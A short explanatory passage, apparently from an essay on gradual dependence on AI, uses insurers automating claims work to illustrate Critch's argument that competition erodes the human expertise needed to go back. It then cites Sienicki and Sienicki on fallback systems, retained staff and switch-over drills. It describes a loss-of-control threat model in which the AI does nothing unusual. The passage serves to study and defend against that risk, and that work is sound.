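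This kind of dependence can grow without anyone deciding to accept it. The first insurer to automate can easily go back, because the industry is still full of people who know the work. Each insurer that automates later leaves fewer of those people, which makes going back harder for the whole industry. But the insurer saves money, and most of the added difficulty falls on others. This kind of competition is central to Critch's argument, and it doesn't require the AI to do anything unusual.

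Organisations can also measure and reduce their dependence on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over to the fallback. An insurer could turn its AI off for a day each quarter and count how many claims its staff process. A regulator that collected these figures from every insurer could see whether the industry could still work without AI, and could require more staff or a simpler backup system while experienced people were still available to hire.
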